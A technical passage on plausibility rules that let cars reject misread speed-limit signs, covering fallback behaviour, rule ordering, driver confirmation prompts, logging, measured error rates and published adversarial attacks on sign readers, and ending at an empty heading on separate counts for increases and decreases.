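The map's town boundary, road class and curvature are all looked up from one estimate of the car's position, so if that estimate places the car on a parallel road, all three can be wrong and still be consistent with each other. The car's motion can reveal some of these errors, because yaw rate divided by speed gives the curvature of the path it is driving. At 35 mph in a bend with an 80-metre radius, the car turns at about 11 degrees per second. If the map shows a straight road there, the car is probably somewhere else, and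 the software should stop using the map for its zone rule until the map's curvature matches the measured curvature again.

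## Deciding what the car does when a reading fails

When a rule rejects a reading, the car still needs something to show the driver and a speed to hold. The old limit may no longer apply, because the camera detected a sign that may mark a real change. Suppose a car on a 70 km/h road in Germany misreads a 50 sign as 150. The vocabulary test rejects the 150, but if the car does nothing else, it continues with a limit of 70 where the true limit is 50.

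### Possible reactions

The simplest response is to discard the failed reading and keep the last accepted limit. This works well when a sign repeats the current limit. If the camera misreads the third 40 sign on a street as 90, the display correctly stays at 40. But if the rejected sign marked a change, the display shows an outdated limit with no indication that it is wrong.

Showing no limit avoids this. Mercedes-Benz has a separate display for cases where the car can't determine the limit, for example because signs are missing, and Tesla may leave the sign off the touchscreen. But without a limit to compare the car's speed with, the driver gets no speed warning, and the cruise control gets no speed to hold.

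*Method and device for recognizing road signs* (Niem and Ibele, 2012), from Bosch, bases the choice on how reliable the camera and the map are. The camera's reliability factor falls in fog, heavy rain or snow, at night and on winding roads, and the map's falls with age. If the map lists a limit but the camera detects no sign in good weather, the display shows nothing, because the camera would probably have detected a sign if there were one. If both sources are unreliable, the display shows a sign that either of them reports, for safety. This logic handles missing signs better than misread ones. In good weather, a sign that only the camera recognises goes straight to the display, so on a street with no limit in the map, the altered 35 would appear as 85.

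A car can also fall back on the map's limit. Stenneth (2020), in *Method and system for handling misclassification of speed signs*, a patent of the map company HERE, calculates a reliability factor from the number the camera read and the mean and standard deviation of vehicle speeds recorded at the sign. If the factor is below a threshold, the car shows the map's limit. If it is above the threshold, the car shows the camera's reading and may also correct the map. The method is meant to catch errors such as the camera mistaking a distance on a direction sign for a speed limit. If vehicles pass a sign at 34 mph on average, with a standard deviation of 4 mph, a reading of 85 is almost 13 standard deviations above the average, while a reading of 35 is a quarter of a standard deviation above it.

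Falling back on the map is least reliable at new roadworks, where the map still has the old limit. Stenneth expects data from thousands of vehicles to get the new signs into the map within a few hours, but that doesn't help the first drivers to pass them.

Another possibility is to display the doubtful value but withhold it from the cruise control. The driver can then judge the number by looking at the sign and the road. Mercedes-Benz already separates display from control in a different situation. Its driver display can show two speed limits at once, but only the left one goes to the limiter or the distance-keeping cruise control. The display has to mark a withheld value clearly, or the driver will assume that the car is following it. Volvo Cars' *Automatic speed limiter* uses greenish yellow for an active limiter, grey for standby and amber for temporary standby. A carmaker could mark doubtful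 limits in a similar way. An impossible value such as 150 is better left off the display.

With the last two options, the car looks for more evidence. Waiting for a second sign requires nothing from the driver, but the car may have to travel several kilometres to reach one. Asking the driver is quicker, but it takes the driver's attention and adds no protection if the driver confirms every prompt out of habit.

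### Why increases and decreases need different treatment

As with the thresholds of the jump rule, the best reaction depends on whether the new reading is higher or lower.

| New reading | If the car accepts it | If the car refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and false | The cruise control may speed up beyond the limit | The car correctly stays at the old speed |
| Higher and true | The car correctly speeds up | The car stays slow until the driver or another sign raises the limit |
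| Lower and false | The car may slow down where nobody behind expects it | The car correctly stays at the old speed |
| Lower and true | The car correctly slows down | The car enters a town or roadworks too fast |

A short calculation turns these costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that the reading is correct, F the cost of accepting a false reading and R the cost of refusing a correct one. Accepting costs (1 − p)F on average, and refusing costs pR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

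p > F / (F + R)

For an increase, F is large, and R is small because a driver stuck at a low limit can press the accelerator. With F = 20 and R = 1, the car should accept the reading only if it is more than 95% likely to be correct. For a decrease, R may be larger than F, and with F = 5 and R = 10, a probability of 33% is enough. These values are invented, and a carmaker would have to estimate its own, but the two thresholds stay far apart under most reasonable assumptions.

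R is high for decreases because speed matters so much in a crash. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 69 metres from 120 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction time. A car that wrongly rejects a 60 sign at roadworks and continues at 120 therefore needs four times the distance to stop for a worker or a queue.

False decreases can also cause problems. In a forum post, *speed limit sign reading fail*, a Tesla owner reports that the car changed the limit from 55 to 30 mph after passing a sign on a winding stretch of highway near Crescent City, California. Autopilot then would not go faster than 35 mph. This is only one owner's account, but many jump rules would accept a 25 mph drop, so the driver needs an easy way to override the limit.

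The carmaker can also reduce F for decreases by making the car slow down gently. At 2 m/s², a car loses about 22 km/h in three seconds, which gives the driver time to press the accelerator and the traffic behind time to react. If the car only stops accelerating and coasts, a false decrease does even less harm. It is therefore reasonable for the car to respond mildly to a doubtful decrease, but a doubtful increase should not change its speed until there is better evidence.

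### Continental's rule matrix and state machine

Continental, a German car parts supplier, patented a design that separates the decision about a sign from its execution. *Verfahren und Vorrichtung zur Erkennung von verkehrsrelevanten Informationen* (Groitzsch and Schorn, 2013; European patent EP2149132) describes software that first reduces the camera data and the map data separately to the few relevant facts. It follows each sign from one camera frame to the next and, once the sign has been out of view for a certain time, assumes that the car has passed it. It then discards irrelevant signs, such as those above other lanes of a motorway. It also combines map data for the current position with a preview of the road ahead. The camera data and the map data each produce a vector, a list of numbers in which every position has a fixed meaning.

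The camera and the map rarely report a change at the same moment, because a sign's position in the map often differs from its real one. The first report therefore starts a distance counter. If the other source also reports a change before the counter reaches its maximum, the rules run immediately. Otherwise they run at the maximum distance with data from only one source. In another version, the rules run immediately after a camera report and are delayed only after a map report.

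The rules are rows in a table, the rule matrix. As an example of its size, Groitzsch and Schorn give 200 rules with 25 input signals and five output signals. Each rule consists of up to ten conditions, all of which must hold, and each condition has five entries: an input, an operator, a second input, a second operator and a constant. The third rule in their example contains these two conditions:

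| Entries in the matrix | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 0, 0 | Input 1 is less than input 2 |
| 1, 8, 5, 6, 27 | Input 1 minus input 5 is at most 27 |

In the operator positions, 4 means "less than", 6 means "at most", 8 means subtraction, and a zero leaves an entry empty. The program goes through the matrix row by row and stops at the first rule that is true. It then reads the outputs from the same row of a second table. The third rule's outputs are 3, 3, 7, 1 and 2. If no rule is true, the program uses a default row of zeros.

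The patent doesn't name these inputs and outputs, so the example shows only the format. But the format suits plausibility checks well, because a single condition can hold "reading minus accepted limit is greater than 30", or "reading is greater than the legal maximum" if that maximum is one of the inputs. Because the first true rule applies, an exception must come before the general rule. A row that accepts low limits at roadworks would have no effect below a row that rejects every large decrease.

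The matrix outputs an action, which goes to a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state only in defined ways. A main state machine determines the speed limit the car shows or sends to the cruise control. Others can track special surroundings, such as roadworks or a stretch with variable signs. An action may also leave the state unchanged, so a refusal could work by keeping the accepted limit.

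The state machine sends its current state back to the rule matrix, so the same 60 sign can lead to one action on an open motorway and another after the car has entered roadworks. The rules run only when the camera or the map provides new information, but the state machine runs continuously to track how long each sign remains valid. If a sign no longer seems to apply, the state machine can rerun the rules without waiting for a new sign.

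When the car crosses a border, the software can replace the whole rule matrix or switch individual rules on and off. Developers can maintain the matrix in a spreadsheet and export both tables with a macro, and the car checks that the tables are valid while it runs. A traffic lawyer could read the spreadsheet, which is a practical advantage over rules scattered through the code. With 200 rules, though, it may still be hard to predict which one will come first in an unusual situation.

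Groitzsch and Schorn also deal with two valid limits on one post, such as 120 in general and 80 in the wet. The program runs the matrix once for each limit and gives each its own state machine. If the car can't tell which condition applies, the carmaker can have it output the lower limit, the higher one or both. Outputting the higher one is questionable for cruise control, since the system would receive 120 even on a wet road. Showing the driver both limits and sending the cruise control only the lower one would be safer.

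### A procedure for the four rules

The patent's method resolves conflicts between a camera and a map in general, but a smaller procedure can run the vocabulary, maximum, zone and jump rules on a single reading. In the pseudo-code below, r is the reading, a is the accepted limit, M is the legal maximum, and U and D are the largest normal increase and decrease. A "held" value is a doubtful one that the car remembers until it has more evidence.

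```
judge(r):
    lower = (a is known and r < a)
    if r is not on the country's list of limits:     return HARD
    if r > M for this country and road class:        return HARD
    if r is outside the usual range for the zone
       and not (roadworks and lower):                return SOFT
    if a is known and r - a > U:                     return SOFT
    if a is known and a - r > D and not roadworks:   return SOFT
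    return PASS

handle(r, place):
    result = judge(r)
    if result is SOFT and r = held
       and place is at least 100 m past held_place:
        result = PASS
    if result is PASS:
        a = r
        held = none
    if result is SOFT:
        held = r
        held_place = place
        if a is known and r < a:
            show r as unconfirmed and stop accelerating
        else:
            keep a and ask the driver about r
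    log r and result
```

A hard refusal means that the reading is impossible if the tables are correct. The car discards it, and neither a second sign nor the driver can restore it. A soft refusal means only that the reading is unlikely, so a second sign or the driver can still make it the accepted limit. The weather station guidelines distinguish "erroneous" from "doubtful" values for the same reason.

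The order of the rules affects whether a refusal is hard or soft. It doesn't affect whether a reading passes at the first attempt, because the reading has to satisfy all four rules. On an ordinary street in California, an 85 breaks both the maximum rule and the jump rule. The maximum rule runs first, so the refusal is hard. If the jump rule ran first, the refusal would be soft, and a second altered sign could make 85 the accepted limit.

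The order also goes from the most certain information to the least. The vocabulary test needs only the country, and the maximum rule also needs the road class. The zone rule depends on less certain evidence about the surroundings. The jump rule comes last because it compares the reading with an earlier one, which may have been wrong.

Missing data should make the rules looser. If the road class is missing, M falls back to the national or state maximum, and if the zone is unknown, the procedure skips the zone rule. If the navigation system has a road class but low confidence in which road the car is on, the maximum rule should give a soft refusal instead of a hard one, so that a correct limit can still be accepted.

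The geometry rule has no line of its own because its most useful part, the speed cap for bends, belongs in the cruise control. Any speed offset the driver sets also belongs there, after the check. If the software added 5 mph to a correct reading of 70 before the maximum rule ran, the resulting 75 would exceed a maximum of 70 and the car would reject a valid sign.

### A 60 sign at motorway roadworks

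Take a car on a German motorway with an accepted limit of 120 km/h. The signs ahead of some roadworks show 80 and then 60, but a truck hides the 80, so the camera reads 60 directly after 120. Let D be 50.

The 60 is on the German list, below the ceiling of 130 for posted signs, and at the lower end of the usual motorway range. But the decrease of 120 − 60 = 60 is more than D. Unless the car knows about the roadworks, the jump rule gives a soft refusal even though the reading is correct.

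The procedure shows the 60 as unconfirmed, and the car stops accelerating. The driver can brake at once, and the car has already lost some speed by the time the second sign confirms the limit. If the car instead kept to 120 km/h until a second sign 400 metres after the first, it would take 12 seconds to get there. It would then need another 208 metres to slow to 60 at a gentle 2 m/s², so it would reach the correct speed about 600 metres after the first sign.

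The result is better if the camera has detected warning beacons or yellow lane markings, because the roadworks condition in the last jump test then prevents the refusal. The car accepts the 60 at the first sign and reaches that speed after about 208 metres. It would do the same with D = 80, which allows for two normal steps of 40.

At the end of the site, a sign raises the limit to 120 again. With U = 30, the increase of 60 triggers a soft refusal, so the car stays at 60 and shows the driver a question about the new limit. If the driver doesn't answer, the car continues at 60 until it reads a second 120 sign. This is annoying and, on a busy motorway, not entirely safe, so the larger U suggested for town exits should apply here too.

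### How cars ask the driver

Several carmakers already let the driver decide whether a new limit becomes the set speed. BMW (2023) describes a manual and an automatic setting in the iX manual. In the manual setting, a SET icon appears and the driver presses a button to adopt the limit. In the automatic setting, the car adopts the limit without confirmation, and the driver can press the button to return to the previous set speed. BMW warns in the X5 manual that the set speed "can be incorrectly adjusted or called up by mistake".

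Kia's *Changing set speed*, from a British manual, describes an arrow that points up or down when the limit changes. The driver then changes the set speed, but the function doesn't work for limits below 30 km/h (20 mph). Kia's *Auto set speed change (if equipped with navigation)*, from an American manual, describes a function that changes the set speed automatically if the driver has set the cruise control to exactly the posted limit. It works only on roads with a limit above 45 mph, which keeps automatic changes off most town streets. This condition may not stop the car from acting on a 35 misread as 85, because the 85 would meet the condition if the car takes the limit from the sign.

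The manuals differ most in what the car does when the driver doesn't respond to a detected limit. According to Chevrolet's *Speed Limit Assist*, the driver can confirm the limit with one button or reject it with another, and if the driver does neither, the car adopts it. In a cruise control, this is the wrong default for a doubtful increase, because an inattentive driver gets the higher speed. It is less worrying in Chevrolet's function, which only caps the car's speed. A false 85 removes the protection of the cap, but the car doesn't accelerate unless the driver presses the pedal.

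Open-source driver assistance programs offer similar choices. batpilot's *speed limit assist* describes an automatic mode and a "User Confirm" mode in sunnypilot. In the second mode, the program tells the driver about a new limit and waits for confirmation before adjusting the speed. FrogPilot's *December 1st, 2024* (2024), the release notes for another program, mentions an on-screen "Confirm New Speed Limits" widget.

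Waiting for confirmation is right when the limit rises, but when it falls, a driver who misses the prompt at a town entrance continues at the old speed. With a plausibility check, the car can adopt every reading that passes and ask only about doubtful increases. When a decrease is doubtful, the car shows it and stops accelerating. The driver then sees far fewer questions and has more reason to take each one seriously.

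The prompt should show both numbers, for example "Sign read as 90. Keep 40?", so that the safe answer is also the easy one. The driver can still answer wrongly, especially if the sign is hard to read.

### When to forget a refused value and what to log

The car shouldn't hold a doubtful value indefinitely while it looks for a second sign to confirm it. If it reads a false 90 in one town and a correct 90 on a rural road half an hour later, the first reading is not evidence for the second. The car should delete the held value when it turns onto another road, accepts a different reading, or has driven a fixed distance, perhaps two kilometres. Distance works better than time, as in Continental's counter. Two kilometres take one minute at 120 km/h and six minutes in a traffic jam at 20, but the car passes the same signs in both cases.

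The question on the display should disappear much sooner, after perhaps ten seconds. If the driver hasn't answered by then, the car should treat a proposed increase as refused, but it can keep showing an unconfirmed decrease until the held value expires. After that, the car can return to the old set speed, though it should accelerate gently because the driver may have got used to the lower one.

The accepted limit also needs to expire, so that a lock-in can't last. If it expires and no other source provides a number, the display should leave the limit blank. The cruise control can hold its current speed but shouldn't raise it.

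To find out later whether a refusal was right, engineers need more than the rejected number. A useful log entry contains:

- the reading, its confidence score and a small image of the sign
- the accepted limit, the set speed and the car's actual speed
- the rule that refused the reading and the value of M, U, D or the zone range it used
- the road class, the position with its probability, and the versions of the map and the legal table
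- the condition of the camera, such as darkness or a dirty windscreen
- the next sign the car read, and whether the driver braked, accelerated or answered a prompt

The next sign and the driver's reaction are the most useful entries, because they help separate false rejections from real errors. Neither is conclusive, since drivers often exceed a correct limit and the next sign may belong to a new zone. An engineer can usually settle a doubtful case by looking at the image.

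If the maximum rule rejects the same number at three different signs on one road, the legal table or the car's estimated position is probably wrong. The car can then treat the road class as unknown and apply the looser national or state maximum. If many cars reject the same sign, someone may have altered it, or the road authority may have raised the limit.

FrogPilot's *August 9th, 2025 Update* (2025) describes this kind of logging in public software. The program collects places where OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, has no speed limit or has one that differs from the dashboard or the map service Mapbox. It processes the collected limits after the drive so that users can correct the map. Using this method for refused readings would require an extra step, because a mismatch may come from a misread sign, and a false 85 should not end up in the map that later cars use to check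 their readings.

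## Measuring what the rules catch and what they miss

Suppose a two-lane town street in California has a true limit of 35 mph, which is also the currently accepted limit. The camera then misreads the first digit of a repeated 35 sign as a higher one, giving 45, 55, 65, 75 or 85. A reading of 95 is also possible, but the vocabulary test rejects it. In this example the legal maximum is 65, which California allows on such roads after a study. The jump threshold of 20 and the upper bound of 50 for built-up areas are assumed values.

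| Reading (mph) | Error | Maximum rule (65) | Jump rule (20) | Zone rule (50) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +10 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| 55 | +20 | Passes | Passes | Refuses | Refused |
| 65 | +30 | Passes | Refuses | Refuses | Refused |
| 75 | +40 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refused |
| 85 | +50 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refused |

The maximum rule stops 75 and 85, the jump rule also stops 65, and the zone rule also stops 55. Nothing stops 45.

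With these numbers, the zone rule alone would have given the same result, because its 50 mph ceiling is the lowest of the three. The other rules matter when the zone is unknown. The jump rule then still limits the error to 20 mph. But if the car has also just come from a 55 mph road, the jump rule accepts anything up to 75 mph, and only the maximum rule limits the error, to 30 mph.

### The largest error that can pass

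Together, the rules set one ceiling for any reading:

B = min(M, a + U, Z)

M is the legal maximum, a is the accepted limit, U is the largest permitted increase and Z is the upper bound for the zone. If the true limit is t, a wrong reading that passes can exceed it by at most B − t. On the California street, B is 50 and t is 35, so the error can't exceed 15 mph. The largest error in the table is 10 mph because a reading of 50 would need two wrong digits.

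The rules therefore cap the size of an accepted error but don't prevent it. Lowering Z to 40 would stop the false 45, but some American towns post 45 on their main streets, and the car would reject those signs too. B has to be at least as high as the limits authorities post on that kind of street. For readings below that level, a rule that doesn't use the image can't distinguish an error from a genuine sign.

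A series of errors can also loosen the bound. Once the car has accepted 45, the jump rule allows 65 at the next sign, so without a zone rule two misreadings can add up to 30 mph. Confirmation by a second sign can loosen the bound too, because it can overturn the soft refusals of the zone and jump rules. If the camera makes the same mistake at two signs, 55 and 65 become acceptable, and the bound rises from 50 to 65.

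An error of 10 mph still matters. With the hard braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 35 mph, 25 metres from 45 mph and 90 metres from 85 mph.

In its laboratory, McAfee produced a misreading that none of the three rules in the table would reject. The researchers' own classifier, connected to a webcam, recognised a normal 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence but read an altered one as 45. The alteration also worked on three well-known image networks. This misreading did not occur on the car, where the Mobileye camera read 85, which all three rules would reject.

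The laboratory attack was also targeted, meaning the researchers chose the false value in advance. An attacker who knew the rules and could do the same to a car would pick a number just below the ceiling. The rules would still have reduced the excess from 50 mph to 10 mph.

### Errors that no ceiling catches

A ceiling cannot catch readings that are too low. Take a highway with a limit of 65 mph and a decrease threshold of 30, which is twice the normal step in Texas. A misread first digit can give 55, 45, 35, 25 or 15. The jump rule rejects 25 and 15 but accepts the other three, so the car might show 35 where the traffic around it is doing 65. The accepted error can be three times as large as in the town example. These errors get through because the rule was made lenient with decreases, and a carmaker that measures only false increases will miss them.

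The camera can also read a sign correctly but report the wrong limit, because the sign applies to another lane or type of vehicle. A truck limit of 55 on a 65 mph highway passes every rule, because 55 is a legal limit for that type of road and only a small step down. The recognition software is a better place to catch this error. *Modular Traffic Signs Recognition Applied to On-Vehicle Real-Time Visual Detection* (Moutarde, Bargeton et al., 2009) describes a reader for American signs with an extra neural network that examines the area above the digits to confirm that the sign is a standard speed limit and not one for trucks.

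Other numbers are not speed limits for the road. In some countries, heavy vehicles carry a round plate on the back that shows their own top speed. If a car on a 130 km/h motorway follows a truck with an 80 plate, the false decrease is 50 km/h, which a threshold suited to German rural roads would accept. Numbers on exit boards are slightly easier to reject. If exit numbers are evenly spread, only one in five is a multiple of 5, and the vocabulary test rejects the rest, provided that the sign reader passes on the number it read.

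Finally, when the camera misses a sign, it produces no reading, so no rule runs. The system keeps the old limit until another sign or the map replaces it, or until it expires after a set distance. Road tests suggest this failure is common.

### Error rates on real roads

The most recent figures come from tests on public roads by Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers. It published the results in June 2026, and Auto Express reported that the technology failed to read 25% of road signs. The cars included an MG ZS and a BMW i5, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance as "adequate" in both the 2024 ZS and the 5 Series, with which it groups the i5. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham sees a gap in how Britain and Europe evaluate such systems for approval.

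Plausibility rules can act on wrong readings but not on missing ones, so a single failure rate is of little use for judging them. Fehringer's (2024) bachelor's thesis from Ingolstadt, *Entwicklung und Vergleich von Metriken zur Performancebewertung von Verkehrszeichenerkennungssystemen*, separates the two kinds of failure. It covers three older cars, all of which combined a camera with a digital map. In spring 2023, each car drove a 92.6 km route three times by day and three times by night. The route contained 95 places where the car had to determine the limit, so the 18 drives gave 1,710 results.

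| Car | Right | Wrong | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes E 300 de | 93.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Volkswagen ID.4 | 89.8% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Tesla Model 3 | 88.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| All three | 90.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% |

The 5.6% does not measure misread digits alone, because some of the 95 places had only a default limit or a sign that ended an earlier one, and a wrong result could also come from the map. The Tesla had the most trouble with limits that apply only at certain times. By day it got hardly any of them right, and Fehringer suspects faulty navigation data. The Volkswagen often missed a sign ending a 70 km/h limit on the far side of a three-lane road. It did better there at night, perhaps because fewer trucks and vans blocked the view.

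The cars were right about 90.5% of the time both by day and by night, but the mix of failures changed. At night 6.1% of the results were wrong and 3.4% were missing, compared with 5.2% and 4.3% by day. This matters for plausibility checks because a rule might catch a wrong result but cannot detect a missing one.

The scoring method changes the result more than the time of day does. Fehringer scored the same drives in three ways. Counting every correctly recognised limit gives 90.5%. Deducting ten points for each second of early or late recognition gives 82.3%. If the cruise control also has to respond correctly, the figure is 87.8%. The Volkswagen came first by one overall score and the Mercedes by another. Because the result depends so much on the scoring method, the difference between Thatcham's 25% and Fehringer's 9.5% of wrong or missing limits doesn't show that cars have become worse.

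For misread digits alone, the older French data are more useful. Moutarde and colleagues tested their reader, which used no map, on about 150 minutes of daytime road video containing 281 speed limit signs. It read 250 correctly, missed 29 and misread two. With only two misreads, the observed rate of 0.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.6%.

None of these figures shows how many errors a rule would have stopped. That depends on the size and direction of each error, but Fehringer's categories record only whether the limit was right, wrong or missing, so a carmaker has to collect those details itself.

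### Attacks on commercial sign readers

The rate of deliberate errors is harder to measure, but several groups have tested commercial products. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues used a drone with a small projector to show false speed limit signs to a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera system that owners add to an existing car. The device, fitted in a Renault Captur, changed its display to 90 km/h as the car drove on a city street with a 30 km/h limit. The projection needed to last only a fraction of a second.

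The device only informs the driver, so the false 90 could not make the car accelerate. In a car that uses the reading for cruise control, either an urban upper bound of 60 km/h or a jump rule with U = 30 would reject the 90, but both would accept a projected 50.

The researchers also projected numbers that authorities don't post, and the results weaken the vocabulary test. Of 21 values between 0 and 200, the device ignored 15 and displayed a 5 as 5. It turned the other five into ordinary limits:

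| Projected number | Number on the display |
|---|---|
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |

The device ignored most impossible signs but assigned some to similar real ones, so Nassi and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that it does not ignore them. A vocabulary test placed after such a reader would receive 110 instead of 180 and accept it. Similarly, a reader that can output only real limits may turn exit 69 into a limit of 60 before any rule is applied.

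The broadest study so far, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reports more reassuring results. It tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the United States. The study reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a camera from detecting a sign, and prepared each with two research models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, research model, car and sign. Only two combinations worked, both on the stop sign and with the same car, and each succeeded in all three runs.

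The attacks had a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications, where they were transferred between research models. No attack hid the 25 mph sign from any car. The speed limit tests covered 18 combinations, each run three times. All three runs of a combination always gave the same result, so it is better to count 18 trials than 54. Even if the combinations were independent, 18 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%. The tests also took place on a rooftop car park in sunshine at 5 mph, so they did not cover fast roads or poor light.

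Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for only one to three seconds. When the researchers then hid the sign for up to a minute, these cars still treated it as present until they had driven past its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only for a moment.

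Suppose an attack has probability p of working at any one moment, and the approach contains n independent moments. Hiding a sign has to work at every moment, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ, while showing a false sign has to work only once and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false sign 97%. Wang and colleagues also calculate that the gap can exceed 90 percentage points.

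The memory that protects a car against hidden signs may also keep a wrong value for the whole approach, even if the car accepted it only for a moment. This makes a plausibility check more important for false signs. The car has time to run the check, since all three cars that recognized speed limits showed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test altered numbers on these cars, so their results don't show how often a current car would misread a 35.

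### How many good signs a rule refuses

Correct readings far outnumber misreadings, so even a rule that seldom rejects a correct reading may reject many in total. For example, if 1% of a million readings are wrong, a set of rules that stops 30% of the errors and rejects 0.2% of the correct readings would stop 3,000 errors and reject 1,980 correct readings.

| | Number | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
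| Wrong readings | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct readings | 990,000 | 1,980 | 988,020 |
| All readings | 1,000,000 | 4,980 | 995,020 |

About 60% of the refusals are justified, and the rest reject correct readings. The checks lower the share of errors among accepted readings from 1% to 0.7%. This reduction is modest, but the 3,000 refused errors include the largest ones, because those exceed the ceilings.

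A driver who passes 50 speed limit signs a day gets about 18,000 readings a year. Over that year, the rules would stop 55 errors, miss 128 and reject 36 correct readings, or roughly one correct reading every ten days. Some drivers would see more of these rejections than others, because a missing entry in the legal table affects only those who use the road concerned.

The share of justified refusals depends strongly on how good the camera is. Let w be the share of wrong readings, s the share of errors that the rules stop and f the share of correct readings that they refuse. Then:

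Justified share = ws / (ws + (1 − w)f)

If a better camera lowers w from 1% to 0.1% and the rules stay the same, they stop 300 errors in a million readings and refuse 1,998 correct readings. Only 13% of the refusals are then justified, down from 60%. Restoring the 60% would require lowering f to 0.02%, or one refusal in 5,000 correct readings. Rules tuned for an old camera therefore need new thresholds when the carmaker replaces it.

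### Replaying recorded drives

To measure s and f, engineers can record the camera's readings and the map and position data from many drives, then run the rules on the recordings. They can test a change to a threshold in minutes without putting anyone at risk, and they can run two versions of the rules on the same signs.

Establishing the true limit at each point is laborious. *Verfahren zum Testen eines Assistenzsystems für ein Fahrzeug* (Elgharbawy, Schwarzhaupt and colleagues, 2019), a Daimler patent application aimed mainly at trucks, proposes a way to automate it. The method takes the reference limits from a map, updates them with online data and checks them against the speed of the traffic. The system under test logs its sign events. An event that doesn't match the reference counts as a false positive, and a sign in the reference that the system didn't report counts as a false negative.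 The software then groups the failures by place and type and derives new test cases from them. The application gives no results.

If the reference comes from a map and the car also uses a map, both may contain the same outdated limit. The test then counts an error as a success, much as the combined system did when camera and map agreed on a wrong value. Comparing the limits with traffic speed reveals larger errors of this kind, but rarely a difference of 10 km/h. It makes sense for a person to check the video wherever a rule rejected a reading, plus a random sample of the places where none did. The sample is needed to find errors the rules missed, since the log shows no rejection for them.

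### Injecting wrong values

Recorded drives contain few misreadings, so testers have to add some. Elgharbawy and colleagues do this on a test bench with real control units. They replay the list of objects that a real camera detected, together with simulated map data, and delete or replace individual speed limit signs. In one example, they remove a 30 sign from the drive.

Plausibility rules can be tested exhaustively. At each recorded sign, the program replaces the correct value with every other value on the country's list, one at a time. The American list has 17 values, so 1,000 signs give 16,000 trials. For each sign, the program reports the highest and lowest wrong values that the rules accept. On the California street, the highest should be 50. If the rules accept 60 there, the zone data or the table contains a mistake, which can be found this way before a real misreading occurs.

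When calculating the share of errors stopped, each trial should be weighted by how often the camera actually confuses the two numbers, because some mistakes are more common than others. If the five misreadings of the 35 were equally likely, the rules would stop 80% of them. If six in ten of these misreadings were 45, the rules would stop only 40%. This weighting is useless for deliberate attacks, since the attacker may choose the value, so the highest accepted error is a better measure for them.

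The replay also has to continue after each injected error, because an accepted false 85 can cause a lock-in. A lock-in would count as only one accepted error, but the distance driven with a wrong accepted limit would show how long it lasted.

A recording can't show what the car would have done next, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the injected value, so testing the cruise control requires a simulator or a closed track. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance* (2025), the programme's test protocol for cars, covers cruise control that takes its speed from the recognised limit "with or without driver confirmation". Testers should log the accepted limit and the set speed separately, because where confirmation is required, the driver may not confirm an accepted limit of 85.

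Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, built such a simulator for a related purpose. It tests the software that plans a car's path and speed, not the software that reads signs, and automatic checkers record whether the simulated car obeys each sign. Two of their precautions carry over to plausibility rules. They avoid scenes in which the limit equals the speed the car would drive anyway, because such scenes test nothing. The equivalent for a jump rule is a drive on which the limit hardly ever changes, which would produce almost no false rejections even with a badly chosen threshold. They also use separate maps for training and testing. Similarly, engineers who set U and D from drives around one city should test them on roads elsewhere.

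### Border and roadworks routes

Ordinary commuting contains too few of the situations that cause false rejections, so the test set needs routes chosen for them. A few cases cover most of the weaknesses described so far:

| Route | Change to the recording | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland to the Republic of Ireland | Delay the change of country by 1, 5 and 10 km | The car doesn't treat 100 km/h as 100 mph, or 60 km/h as 60 mph |
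| Minnesota to North Dakota | Keep Minnesota's table active past the border | The car accepts the first 80 mph sign |
| Motorway roadworks | Delete the 80 sign before the 60 | The car slows at the 60 or shows it as unconfirmed |
| End of the roadworks | None | The car accepts the return to 120 |
| Town exit | Delete the town sign | The car accepts the next rural limit after at most two signs |
| Street beside a motorway | Move the position to the other road | No motorway limit becomes the set speed on the street |

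Some of these cases will fail with the thresholds used in earlier examples. For instance, a car with U = 30 rejects the first 120 sign after roadworks. This case is worth running because someone then has to decide whether to widen the threshold or accept the delay.

### How many signs a test needs

Short drives can't measure how often rare errors occur. Euro NCAP's existing test includes a 60-mile drive on mixed roads, according to Autocar. If signs are as frequent as the test points on Fehringer's route, a drive of that length gives about 100 readings. With a false rejection rate of 0.2%, 82% of such drives would contain no false rejections. Euro NCAP (2025) explains in its protocol for trucks that the speed assistance test is meant to check independently what the manufacturer has submitted, not to provide statistically significant evidence.

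To show with 95% confidence that the rules refuse fewer than 0.2% of correct readings, a carmaker would need about 1,500 correct readings in a row without a refusal, or about 1,500 km of driving at the same density of signs. Measuring a rate of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 31,000 readings. That is a lot for one test car but very little for a fleet of customers' cars, if they record refusals as described earlier. Both figures assume independent readings. A thousand passes of the same sign provide far fewer than a thousand independent readings, so the number of different signs matters more than the distance driven.

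### Separate counts for increases and decreases

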